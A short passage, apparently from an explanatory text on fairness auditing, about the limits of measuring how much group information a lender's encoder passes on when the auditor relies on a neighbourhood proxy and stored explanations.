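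These tests depend on accurate data on A. Suppose the encoder marks neighbourhood by word order and the auditor again uses neighbourhood to estimate each person's group. A classifier could predict the estimated group perfectly, which would suggest that E permits a gap of 100 points when the true figure is 60. If word order marked A itself, the auditor would underestimate the gap. E would permit a gap of 100 points, but the best classifier would predict the estimated group correctly only 80% of the time, which would suggest a gap of 60.

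Stored explanations would also not show how the encoder handled borderline cases. To check whether it wrote "stable employment: no" more readily for people from neighbourhood 1, the auditor would need either the original applications and an independent judgment of each person's employment, or permission to run the encoder on edited files. The records would contain nothing about people discouraged from applying by the lender's advertising or reputation.

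An auditor still could not test the counterfactual definition, because the lender's file on the woman in group 1 would not contain the income she would have had in group 0.
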